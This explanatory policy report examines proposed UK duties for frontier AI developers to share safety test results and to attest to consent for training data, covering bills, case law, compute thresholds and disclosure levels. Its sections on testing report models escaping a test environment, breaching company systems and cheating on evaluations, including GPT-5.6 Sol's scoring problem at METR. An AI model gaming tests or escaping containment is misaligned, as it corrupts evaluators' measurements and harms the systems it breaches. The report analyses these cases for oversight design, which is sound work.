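# A statutory code requiring AI developers to share test results and attest to consent for training data

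## What the code would require and where the two duties come from

A statutory code is a set of duties backed by an Act of Parliament, so a court or regulator can act against a company that ignores it. British politicians have proposed two such duties for companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These companies would have to give the government the results of the tests they run on their models. They would also have to declare that the owners of third-party data, meaning training material the company neither created nor owns, agreed to its use.

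Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman in opposition, promised a "statutory code" on test results in February 2024. The consent duty comes from clause 5 of the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced in November 2023. Neither was law in December 2026, and Parliament could enact one without the other. Test results would go to officials who want to know what a model can do before its public release. A declaration of consent would help writers, photographers and publishers learn whether a company used their work, and on what terms.

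### How developers train and test a model

Most current AI uses machine learning. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes this as software finding patterns in existing data, called training data, to create a statistical model that can then work on new data. A foundation model is trained on a very large amount of data and can do many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model that is among the most capable of its day. The companies that train frontier models are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

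A developer trains a language model on text collected from websites, books, computer code and licensed archives. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, these small adjustments produce a model that can write, translate and program.

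A hypothetical company, the example developer, trains a model of 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so this is roughly 11 trillion words, or some 110 million books of 100,000 words each. Training produces a file of 400 billion numbers. The file contains no catalogue of the training text, so a novelist cannot search it for her book. The developer's records of its sources may be good or poor, but either way they are held inside the company.

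Developers test a model before releasing it. Some tests measure capability, such as whether the model can find and exploit a security hole or give useful help to someone making a biological weapon. Others examine behaviour, such as whether the model stays within the task its user set. A third group tests the safeguards, usually by having testers push the model to answer requests it should refuse. The company learns the results first and decides how much of them to publish. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, Anthropic revealed in the summer of 2026 that versions of its Claude models had breached three companies' computer systems during cybersecurity testing. A government would want to learn of such a finding early.

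Creators want to know whether AI developers have trained on their work. In *AI 8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate*, Holmes (2025) points out that British copyright law lets people mine text and data without a licence only for non-commercial research. He gives the example of a photographer who can no longer make a living while AI developers train on his pictures and pay him nothing. Holmes also cites a survey by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for writers. Only 7% of respondents had given permission for use of their work, and 92% wanted compensation for past use. The respondents were members who chose to reply, and few of them can have known for certain whether a model had trained on their writing, which is the case for requiring a record of training data.

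Copyright owners mostly have to enforce their own rights, and an owner who sues needs evidence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who explains that rights holders generally act through civil litigation and that infringement by training is unlikely to be a crime. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, first claiming that Stability had copied its pictures to train an image generator. By trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and dropped that claim. A list of the pictures in the training data would not have saved the claim, because the missing fact was where the copying took place. A record therefore helps a creator only to the extent that it contains the facts a court will ask about.

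### Test results: the promise and the missing bill

The testing duty began as a voluntary agreement with no legal force. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to cooperate with governments on testing advanced models before and after release. In a Lords exchange of July 2025, which Westminster Brief reproduces, a peer complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 that March without a safety card. A safety card explains how a company tested a model and who did the testing, and the peer said companies had promised these cards at Bletchley.

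Kyle proposed to put the arrangement into law. He told the BBC that companies would have to "release all of the test data" and tell the government what they were testing for, according to Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data*. By "test data" he evidently meant results. In machine learning, a test set is the questions or examples that a developer puts to a model, and sharing these can spoil the test because later models may train on them. Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* reported that companies would also have to tell the government when they intended to develop a system above a certain level of capability, and to conduct safety tests with "independent oversight". Kyle wanted these requirements because he thought legislators and regulators had been too slow to act on social media. Tim Wright, a technology lawyer at Fladgate,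 told Computing that the plans seemed laudable at first sight but needed a lot more work to avoid discouraging investment.

Labour won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's programme for Parliament, was more tentative, saying that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The lawyers Deniston, Edwards and Bond noted in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* that neither the speech nor its briefing notes explained what the requirements would be, and that the list of bills did not include one on AI. They guessed that Kyle's code might be part of the legislation.

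By December Kyle, now technology secretary, had narrowed the proposal he made in opposition, which Computing had described as going significantly further than Bletchley. Hersey reported in *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law* (2024) that Kyle told lawmakers companies would face no stricter conditions on safety testing once the voluntary framework became law. Such a law would mainly have changed what happens to a company that breaks the terms. That would still be useful, because a developer can stop cooperating with a voluntary arrangement when its results are most alarming, but a legal duty would continue to apply.

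The government did not introduce the bill. In the summer of 2025 ministers were still promising a consultation. That October a witness told a parliamentary committee that the consultation was rumoured to be slipping into the new year, and that the government described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to evidence published by UK Parliament. In December 2025 Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, said she expected no overarching AI bill in the next session, according to Hersey's *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* (2025). The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include one.

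Peers asked why in a debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answered that AI is a general-purpose technology and that regulators who already know their sectors should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". A medicines regulator, for example, would deal with AI in medicine. When Lord Harper, a Conservative, pressed her to explain why the government had changed its mind, she gave the same reason.

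The argument is reasonable for a hiring tool or a diagnostic program, but it fits the two duties badly because both concern things that happen before anyone uses the model. A financial regulator can look at how a bank uses a chatbot, but it cannot see the tests that the chatbot's developer ran months earlier or the books in the chatbot's training data. On testing, Lord Watson of Invergowrie said that recent models had exposed serious risks that "originate at the point of development", and that a less scrupulous company than Anthropic might not hold back a dangerous model.

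Those who see no need for a law can point to a record of cooperation. Lloyd told peers that the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, had tested over 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards in response to its findings. Lord Young of Acton took Anthropic's decision to submit its Mythos model to the Institute as proof that companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. Events that autumn weakened this case. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report, based on anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. The Institute confirmed in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By 12 October it was testing the latest generation again, including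 Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A duty to file test results would not have given the Institute the model itself, but it would have given officials the developer's own findings, assuming that an American company obeyed British law over a request from its own government.

### Clause 5 of the Holmes Bill, phrase by phrase

Besides its provisions on training data, Holmes's Bill would set up a regulator, the AI Authority, require businesses to appoint AI officers and put a list of principles into statute. Its only provision on testing is a principle, to which the Authority must have regard, that a business should test its AI "thoroughly and transparently". It contains no duty to send anyone the results. The consent duty would bind developers only through regulations, which clause 5(1)(a) of UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* would require the Secretary of State to make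 after consulting the AI Authority. The Secretary of State would first have to create the Authority through separate regulations, and the Bill sets no deadline for either step.

The regulations would apply to "any person involved in training AI". Kyle had a handful of companies in mind, but this wording would also cover a hospital that uses a vendor's software to train a small program on its own scans.

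Such a person must supply "a record of all third-party data and intellectual property" used in the training. The Bill has no rule on how detailed the record should be. Suppose that web pages supplied 9 trillion of the example developer's 15 trillion tokens, at an average of 1,000 tokens a page. Listing every page would take 9 billion lines, while a single line covering them all would not help anyone find her own work. The Bill does not define "third-party data" either. On an ordinary reading, the term covers everything except the developer's own material, including a Dickens novel long out of copyright, a table of rainfall readings and last week's newspaper.

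The developer must then "assure" the Authority of two things. This is weaker than "prove" because it calls for a statement, and the regulations would have to settle who signs it, what that person must check beforehand and what happens if it is false. Clause 5 would require businesses to let independent auditors accredited by the Authority examine their processes and systems, which offers one way to check.

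The developer would have to give an assurance that it uses "all such data and IP by informed consent" and another that it complies with all applicable copyright and other intellectual property obligations. Since the second already covers copyright law, the first must require something more. Read literally, it would require consent for everything on the record, including material that copyright law leaves anyone free to use. For some of that material, such as Dickens's novels, nobody is in a position to give consent. The clause also does not specify whose consent counts when several people have an interest in one item, such as the writer of an article, the newspaper that published it and the person it describes.

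Clause 5(2) allows the regulations to define informed consent as either express (opt-in), where the owner gives permission beforehand, or implied (opt-out), where the developer may presume permission unless the owner objects. A minister could therefore use the same clause to write a rule stricter than copyright law, or one that treats silence as agreement. Holmes's own 2025 report proposes clause 5 as the remedy for the photographer, yet the same chapter sets out creators' objections to the opt-out scheme the government was then considering for copyright. Under an opt-out rule, the developer would still have to give the second assurance, so the rule would not by itself make unlicensed copying lawful.

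Lord Clement-Jones told peers in June 2026 that content providers and AI developers had already signed 274 commercial licensing agreements, and that the idea that legal licensing is impossible "has always been false". The agreements show that a market exists, but not whether a developer could license 15 trillion tokens to meet the duty.

The Bill has failed twice. It was a private member's bill, which a member introduces without the government's sponsorship, and its first attempt got further than most. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* dates its first reading to 22 November 2023, its second to 22 March 2024 and its third to 10 May 2024, which completed its passage through the Lords. Holmes, in *Motion*, then thanked the Labour front bench for supporting all its principles. The Bill fell when Parliament broke up for the general election before the Commons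 had considered it. Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025. Whittaker, in *AI Regulations for the UK?*, noted that the text was unchanged and warned that relatively few such bills from the Lords become law. Westminster Brief lists only a first reading for this second attempt. A private member's bill lapses at the end of the session in which it was introduced, and that session ended before the King's Speech of May 2026. Labour had supported the clause's principles in opposition but did not take up the clause in office. In 2025 the Lords did vote to make developers more open about their use of copyright works, but by amending a separate bill on data.

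### The legal forms a code can take

Kyle did not say what he meant by "statutory code", and the legal force of such codes varies widely in British law.

The strongest form is a set of binding regulations, which ministers make under powers in an Act. Clause 8 of the Holmes Bill is a fair example. Regulations under it could create offences and impose penalties and fines, but both Houses of Parliament would have to approve any that did. If regulations required the example developer to file its test results by 1 March and it did not, it would be in breach on 2 March. The regulator would only have to show that the results had not arrived.

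A second form is a code of practice that courts take into account. The Highway Code works this way under the Road Traffic Act 1988. Disregarding it is not in itself an offence, but either side in a court case may rely on the failure as evidence of fault. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, courts must also take the Information Commissioner's statutory codes into account where they are relevant. Under a code of this kind, the example developer would not be fined for failing to keep a training data record, but a judge in a copyright case could hold the missing record against it.

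This form suits the consent duty better than the testing duty. A novelist whose book a developer copied has a claim, and the code would help her bring it. But a company's failure to send a report to the government gives nobody a claim. A code on test results would help enforce little unless the Act also created an underlying duty, such as taking reasonable care in releasing a powerful model.

The loosest arrangement is a general duty in an Act, with guidance on how to meet it. British health and safety law has worked like this since 1974. Employers must protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable, the regulator publishes guidance, and an employer may depart from the guidance if it meets the duty by other means. In the June debate Lord Harper proposed something similar for AI, a short Act giving existing regulators a duty to adopt a set of principles. A developer would have more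 room to argue that a two-page summary of its tests was enough, but less certainty, since it might not learn that the summary was too short until a regulator objected.

Regulations have more legal force than guidance, but they are slower to change because they have to go through Parliament. A regulator can revise guidance in weeks, which is useful because the tests that matter for frontier models change from year to year. The sensible design is probably to put the duty to file and the penalty for not filing in regulations, and the list of tests in a code that officials can update.

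Each of these forms needs a body to receive the documents. Clause 5 names an AI Authority that does not exist. The AI Security Institute is the obvious recipient for test results. It has the expertise, but it is part of a government department and has no basis in statute of its own. Kyle said in December 2024 that he would put it at arm's length from government. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, drafted a private member's bill to make it an independent statutory body, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot that decides which of these bills get parliamentary time.

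### The government's position in December 2026

Pressure for a law grew during 2026, and the government's public statements became slightly more open to one. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would consider regulation if the voluntary agreements stopped protecting the public. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It was concerned about discrimination, privacy and the lack of redress for people harmed by AI systems, and objected that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their models.

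Narayan, who had joined the Cabinet when Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, gave two answers within a few weeks. At the Labour conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Buyers told Breese that this overstated the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but is not banned from developing a model. The claim is also odd because, if it were true, creators would have less need of a record, but officials would know no more about what foreign models can do.

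Narayan sounded more open to legislation in his second answer, a speech of 12 October titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). "We will legislate wherever necessary", he said, adding that the government would not rely on law alone. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, as finding "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the measures that accompanied the speech. She was right about those measures. The government's reply to the Joint Committee on 20 November also made no commitment to an AI Bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for the AI Security Institute, according to the summary in Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

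Ten days later Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that he wanted international agreement on four guardrails. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets them out. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. And the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

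The guardrails on openness and independent checking cover much of what Kyle promised. None of the four guardrails deals with consent for training data. They are also requests for now. Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help in evaluating their models. He wants the members of the G20 group of large economies to adopt the guardrails as a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027, although he accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. When MPs asked about a British AI Bill, he indicated that the international principles should come first, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) found no timetable for a bill.

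## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Labour's manifesto promised to bind a "handful of companies", while the Holmes Bill would bind "any person involved in training AI". Each scope suits the duty its author cared about most. Clause 7 of the Bill defines AI as technology for programming or training software to perceive its environment through data, interpret that data, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. The definition sets no minimum size, so a supermarket's sales-forecasting program would probably meet it. Clause 5(2) allows "different provision for different cases", so a minister could ask less of a supermarket than of Google, but probably could not exempt it entirely.

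A narrow scope makes sense for the duty to share test results. Few companies can build a model that might help someone attack a power grid, and officials would learn nothing about that danger from thousands of test results from sales-forecasting models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues for a narrow bill with predictable rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* similarly proposes a regulator for only the most advanced AI development.

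The same scope would be too narrow for a consent duty, because a company can use a great deal of creative work without building a frontier model. It would have missed Stable Diffusion, the image generator over which Getty sued Stability AI in Britain's best-known AI copyright case. The model card for its first version lists 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips. Even at the chips' full theoretical speed, that is about 1.7 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, a sixtieth of the threshold at which the European Union (EU) applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models.

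The two duties therefore need separate scopes, and they don't have to be enacted at the same time. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that a first bill on frontier safety does not have to deal with every AI issue.

### Training compute and the thresholds abroad

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before the run starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against the number of chips and the hours they ran. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* describes the EU, California and New York laws as aimed at general-purpose models that take a lot of compute to train.

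The EU sets two thresholds based on training compute. European Commission guidance treats a model as general-purpose from about 10²³ operations if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider takes on heavier duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its fullest duties for those with group revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also legislated for frontier developers.

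The example developer can estimate the number of operations in its training run with a rule of thumb. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur when the model makes its prediction, and about four more occur when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameter. For 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

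| Threshold | Operations | Further test | The example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Generates language, or images or video from text | 360 times the threshold |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | None, but the provider may contest the presumption | 3.6 times the threshold |
| California | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | 36% of the threshold |
| New York, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | 36% of the threshold |

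So the same model would be subject to the EU's heaviest duties but not covered by either American law. At its present size, it would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations.

The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token. But many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each token. If the example model activated 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, training would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the model would fall below the EU's systemic-risk threshold too.

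Coverage also depends on which stages of training count. After the main run, developers often teach a model to reason by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about six. California counts this stage, as well as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), so the example developer would cross its threshold after another 20 trillion tokens of attempts. Under a British code that counted only the main run, the model's total would stay at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations however much reasoning training followed.

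Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers, is harder to deal with. Training a model of 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, yet the model may acquire much of the larger model's ability. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. A British code could do the same, although officials would have to know which model had supplied the answers.

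Training methods also improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a developer could match the example model two years later with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, too few for the EU to presume systemic risk. Cheaper chips, on the other hand, let more companies cross the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional. Whatever figure Parliament chose, ministers would need the power to change it by regulations.

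### Revenue, capability and designation

A revenue test spares small companies the paperwork, but it measures their ability to pay for compliance and is a poor guide to how dangerous their models are. A laboratory that has raised billions of pounds from investors but sells nothing yet has no revenue. For that reason, California's approach is sensible. It uses compute to identify the models covered and revenue to decide how much to require of each developer.

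Measured capability comes closer to what officials worry about. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill in September 2026 to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines this as a system able to cause serious damage to national security by neutralising or circumventing the authorities. Such a definition would cover a small but dangerous model, but applying it requires testing the model first, which the developer usually does. If the duty to report depended on a bad result, a company could avoid reporting by testing less.

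Designation means that a minister or regulator names the companies covered. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 already lets the Treasury designate technology suppliers on which the financial system depends. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its number of users. Designation works well for distilled models and new methods, but it invites lobbying, and a company could release a model while officials were still deciding.

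For test results, the best arrangement is probably a compute threshold that applies automatically, with a power to designate models below it. Neither the threshold nor the power helps much with consent. Chips rarely run near their theoretical speed, so training the first Stable Diffusion may have used less compute than even the EU's threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations. A consent duty would work better if it depended on what the company does, for example whether it trains a generative model on other people's works and offers it to the public, with an exemption for very small projects.

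### Getty v Stability AI and models trained abroad

All these tests leave open where the training has to take place. Copyright is territorial, so British law covers copying in the United Kingdom but not in Virginia, where American law applies. Getty accused Stability of taking 12 million images from its website, according to Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*. Stability did not deny copying images from Getty's library, but argued that none of the copying took place in Britain.

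Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains why Getty abandoned its training claim shortly before closing submissions. Some of Stability's staff and contractors worked in Britain, so Getty had reason to think some of the copying had happened there. But the training process was complicated, Stability had kept limited records, and Getty failed to follow up properly on new leads in the documents Stability disclosed. At trial, Stability's witnesses testified that all the training had run on cloud servers abroad and that nobody would have needed to download the datasets to a British computer.

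Getty still had an argument about importing the finished model. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 prohibits commercial dealing in an "infringing copy" by someone who knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. An imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith records that Getty did not claim the model stored its photographs. Getty argued that the model's weights, or parameters, were themselves an infringing copy because producing them in Britain would have been unlawful.

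The judge rejected this on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" can be intangible, as SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports, so the law on imports can apply to software. But she found that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works, as quoted in Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*. On her reading, something made using infringing copies is not necessarily an infringing copy itself. Getty won only a limited trade mark finding, over images on which the model had reproduced Getty's watermarks.

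That December the same judge gave Getty permission to appeal. She explained in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) that reasonable lawyers could disagree about the meaning of "infringing copy" and that no court had considered the phrase in relation to an AI model. She also dismissed the abandoned claims, but insisted that the order explain how they had ended so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them. It is therefore still undecided whether training in Britain on unlicensed work is lawful.

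The appeal had not changed the law by the end of 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026) predicted that the Court of Appeal would not decide before 2027. A win for Getty could have large effects. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) observes that a ruling for Getty could have meant that downloading any generative model trained on unlicensed work in Britain was an infringement. A win would matter less for a chatbot on a foreign server, because its British users never receive the weights.

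Narayan's claim that copyright law already made frontier training illegal in Britain therefore went much further than the courts had. Breese reports that Narayan was explaining why Britain had in effect banned superintelligence. Buyers, the lawyer who corrected him, thought he meant that rights over very large datasets were difficult and expensive to obtain. Developers can lawfully train on material they own or have licensed. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing told Breese that he knew of no leading case on training with copyright works.

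The government's 2026 report on copyright and AI partly supported Narayan. It concluded that several stages of developing a model probably infringe copyright if a company carries them out in Britain without permission, which still falls well short of a ban. DWF's *AI safety and sovereignty* reports that Cosine, a British company, presents its Lumen Sovereign as a frontier model trained entirely in Britain. Cosine used Isambard-AI, the country's most powerful AI supercomputer.

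### Training in Britain or supply to British users

A code that applied only to training in Britain would cover very few frontier models. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, all of them together would need about six months to train the example developer's model, and the large American companies have no reason to wait that long. Any company that did train in Britain could avoid the code by renting servers abroad. Onward's *Permission to learn* argues that copyright law already drives training to the United States, Japan and Singapore. The think tank wants looser copyright rules, but lawyers on other sides of the debate also accept that the major developers train abroad.

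The EU's rules cover any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. A recital to the AI Act expressly applies this to copyright, so that a provider cannot gain an advantage by training in a country with weaker rules. Britain could copy this approach and, as the EU does, require foreign companies to appoint a local representative to deal with the regulator.

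Supply works less well as a trigger for the duty to share test results, though, because a model can do damage before it has any users. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A duty that began on release day would not cover such an event if the company never released the model. A better rule would require any company that supplies a frontier model to British users to report on all its frontier models, including those it is still testing or uses only internally.

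Under a supply trigger, the two assurances in clause 5 of the Holmes Bill would have different effects on developers that train models abroad. A developer that copied novels in California could truthfully state that it had complied with all "applicable" copyright obligations if an American court considered the copying fair use. The assurance of informed consent would still oblige it to say whether the novelists had agreed. British authors could therefore learn something about foreign models from the consent assurance rather than the copyright one, but foreign developers would also resist it most.

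### Whether companies would withhold their models

A company can avoid a rule that covers models supplied in a country by not supplying them there. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU its next Llama model able to handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in spring 2023 after an order from the data protection regulator, then restored it about a month later with new privacy notices and controls. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a company would give up less by leaving.

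The threat to leave Britain is not very convincing as a response to a duty to file test results. Companies run these tests anyway, and the largest already have to report to authorities in the EU and California. If the British form asked for similar information, the extra cost would be trivial compared with the revenue from British customers. The main reason to leave would be fear that British officials might leak the results or use them to block a release.

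Consent is different, because some developers say they could not comply at any cost. Computer Weekly's *UK copyright law unfit for protecting creative workers from AI* reports that Anthropic, in a lawsuit with music publishers, argued it could not license enough text to train a model like Claude "at any price". Anthropic was defending itself against a claim for damages, so it had reason to put the case strongly. But Oliver Howley, a technology lawyer at Proskauer who has advised clients trying to build licensing programmes, says in Mondaq's *Q&A* that the practical barriers were immense "even for a fraction" of a typical set of training data. He adds that legal uncertainty already affects where some companies deploy their products and invest.

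If they are right, a rule requiring express consent for every item would force the example developer to either withdraw or sign a false declaration. Withdrawal would do little for creators, because the model would already have been trained on their work and they would receive neither payment nor a record of its use. Requiring companies to disclose which material has consent and which does not would give them much less reason to leave, though it would disappoint those who want the code to stop unlicensed training.

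### Open weights, adapted models and dataset sellers

Withdrawal hardly works for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once people have copies, neither the developer nor a regulator can recall them. The duties therefore have to fall on the company that first publishes the weights, and it must file its test return before publication. The EU exempts some open-source models from part of its documentation requirements but not from its copyright duties, and it gives no exemption to open-source models with systemic risk.

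It can be hard to say who that first company is. Researchers at a Munich university and at the company Runway did the work behind Stable Diffusion, and Stability supplied cloud computing for the first version. Nine pages of the High Court's judgment concern who was legally responsible for that version. A code could avoid some of this uncertainty by requiring the partners in a joint project to name one of themselves as the developer before training begins, and by holding all of them responsible if they do not.

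More companies adapt another firm's model than train their own. European Commission guidance generally treats a company as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the compute used for the original. For the example developer's model, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A law firm that fine-tuned the model on 10 billion tokens of its own documents would use 2.4 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the original total, and the code could reasonably exempt the firm. But a similarly small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. The campaign group ControlAI proposes a separate licence for companies that build on a licensed model, to ensure their changes remain safe. A lighter rule would require a new test return only from a company that changed a frontier model's safeguards or dangerous capabilities and then offered the model to others.

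A developer that adapts another company's model should attest to consent only for the training data it added. It cannot know what the original developer used, so its declaration about 15 trillion tokens it has never seen would be worthless. For that data, a reference to the original developer's filing would be enough.

Dataset sellers don't train models, so a code aimed at developers would miss them, although the Holmes Bill's phrase "any person involved in training AI" might include them. Copyright law already treats their business separately. Mondaq's *Where Are We On Copyright And AI In The UK?* notes that the text and data mining exception the government once favoured would have permitted copying but would not have protected dataset providers that distribute works. If the example developer bought an archive of 2 million news articles, the seller would know which publishers had supplied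 them and under what contracts, but the developer might know only the price. A seller whose dataset goes into a covered model should therefore have to tell the developer where the works came from and on what terms, even if only the developer has to file with the government.

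## Specifying the test results to be handed over

Kyle's phrase "all of the test data" leaves unclear how much a developer would have to send. One company might submit a one-sentence summary, while another might submit everything its model wrote during testing. Computing reported that Kyle wanted the results to help the government's testing institute "reassure the public that independently, we are scrutinising" the most advanced AI. Officials cannot scrutinise a developer's conclusions without seeing the evidence for them, so a code would have to specify the level of detail.

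### Five levels of detail

At minimum, a developer could file a summary judgement like the one in the introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of three models. OpenAI treats all three as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and none as High in AI self-improvement. An official who received only this judgement would not know how close the models came to the self-improvement threshold, or whether a rival would have set the same threshold. According to SCL, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their own systems meet them.

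The next level is a score for each test. Scores let an official track one company's models over time, as long as the company keeps running the same tests in the same way. They are a poor basis for comparing two companies.

If the developer adds the full test conditions, an official can judge whether a score is likely to be too low or too high. An outside tester with access to the model could also repeat the test to check the result.

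Complete transcripts record everything the model received, wrote and did in each attempt. They show why an attempt failed, which matters because a model that lost its connection after ten minutes may be as dangerous as one that succeeded. They also let officials check the scoring. But 1,000 attempts of 5 million tokens each would contain nearly 4 billion words, so officials would have to read a sample and search the rest with software.

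The fullest disclosure includes the test's questions, simulated computer systems, answer key and scoring program. An official can use these materials to check whether the test measures what the developer claims and to run it on another company's model. They are also the most damaging part to leak, because a leak can spoil the test.

The right minimum for a routine test return is probably scores with full test conditions, plus a power to demand transcripts and test materials when a result needs explaining.

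### Why a score alone misleads

Suppose the example developer tests whether its model can break into a simulated company network and retrieve a marked file. In ten attempts, the model succeeds legitimately in three, fails in three, and cheats in four by copying the file from a folder that the testers forgot to lock. If the developer counts the four cheating attempts as failures, the success rate is 30%. If it counts them as successes, the rate is 70%. If it discards them, the rate is three out of six, or 50%.

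The same choice arose in June 2026, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it does not measure how long the model can keep running. METR (2026) obtained these estimates:

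| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given, because the estimate is far outside the test's reliable range |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which explains why the interval is so wide. Its upper end is more than five years of work for one person, at 2,000 hours a year. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. A return that gave only "11.3 hours" would follow METR's standard method but give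 an official far too much confidence in the result.

Chance adds more uncertainty when a developer makes few attempts. A common way to express it for a success rate is the Wilson interval. Let p be the observed success rate, n the number of attempts and z the constant 1.96, which corresponds to 95% confidence. Then:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

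For the example developer's three honest successes in ten, p is 0.3 and n is 10:

centre = (0.3 + 0.192) ÷ 1.384 = 0.356

half-width = 1.96 × √(0.0210 + 0.0096) ÷ 1.384 = 0.248

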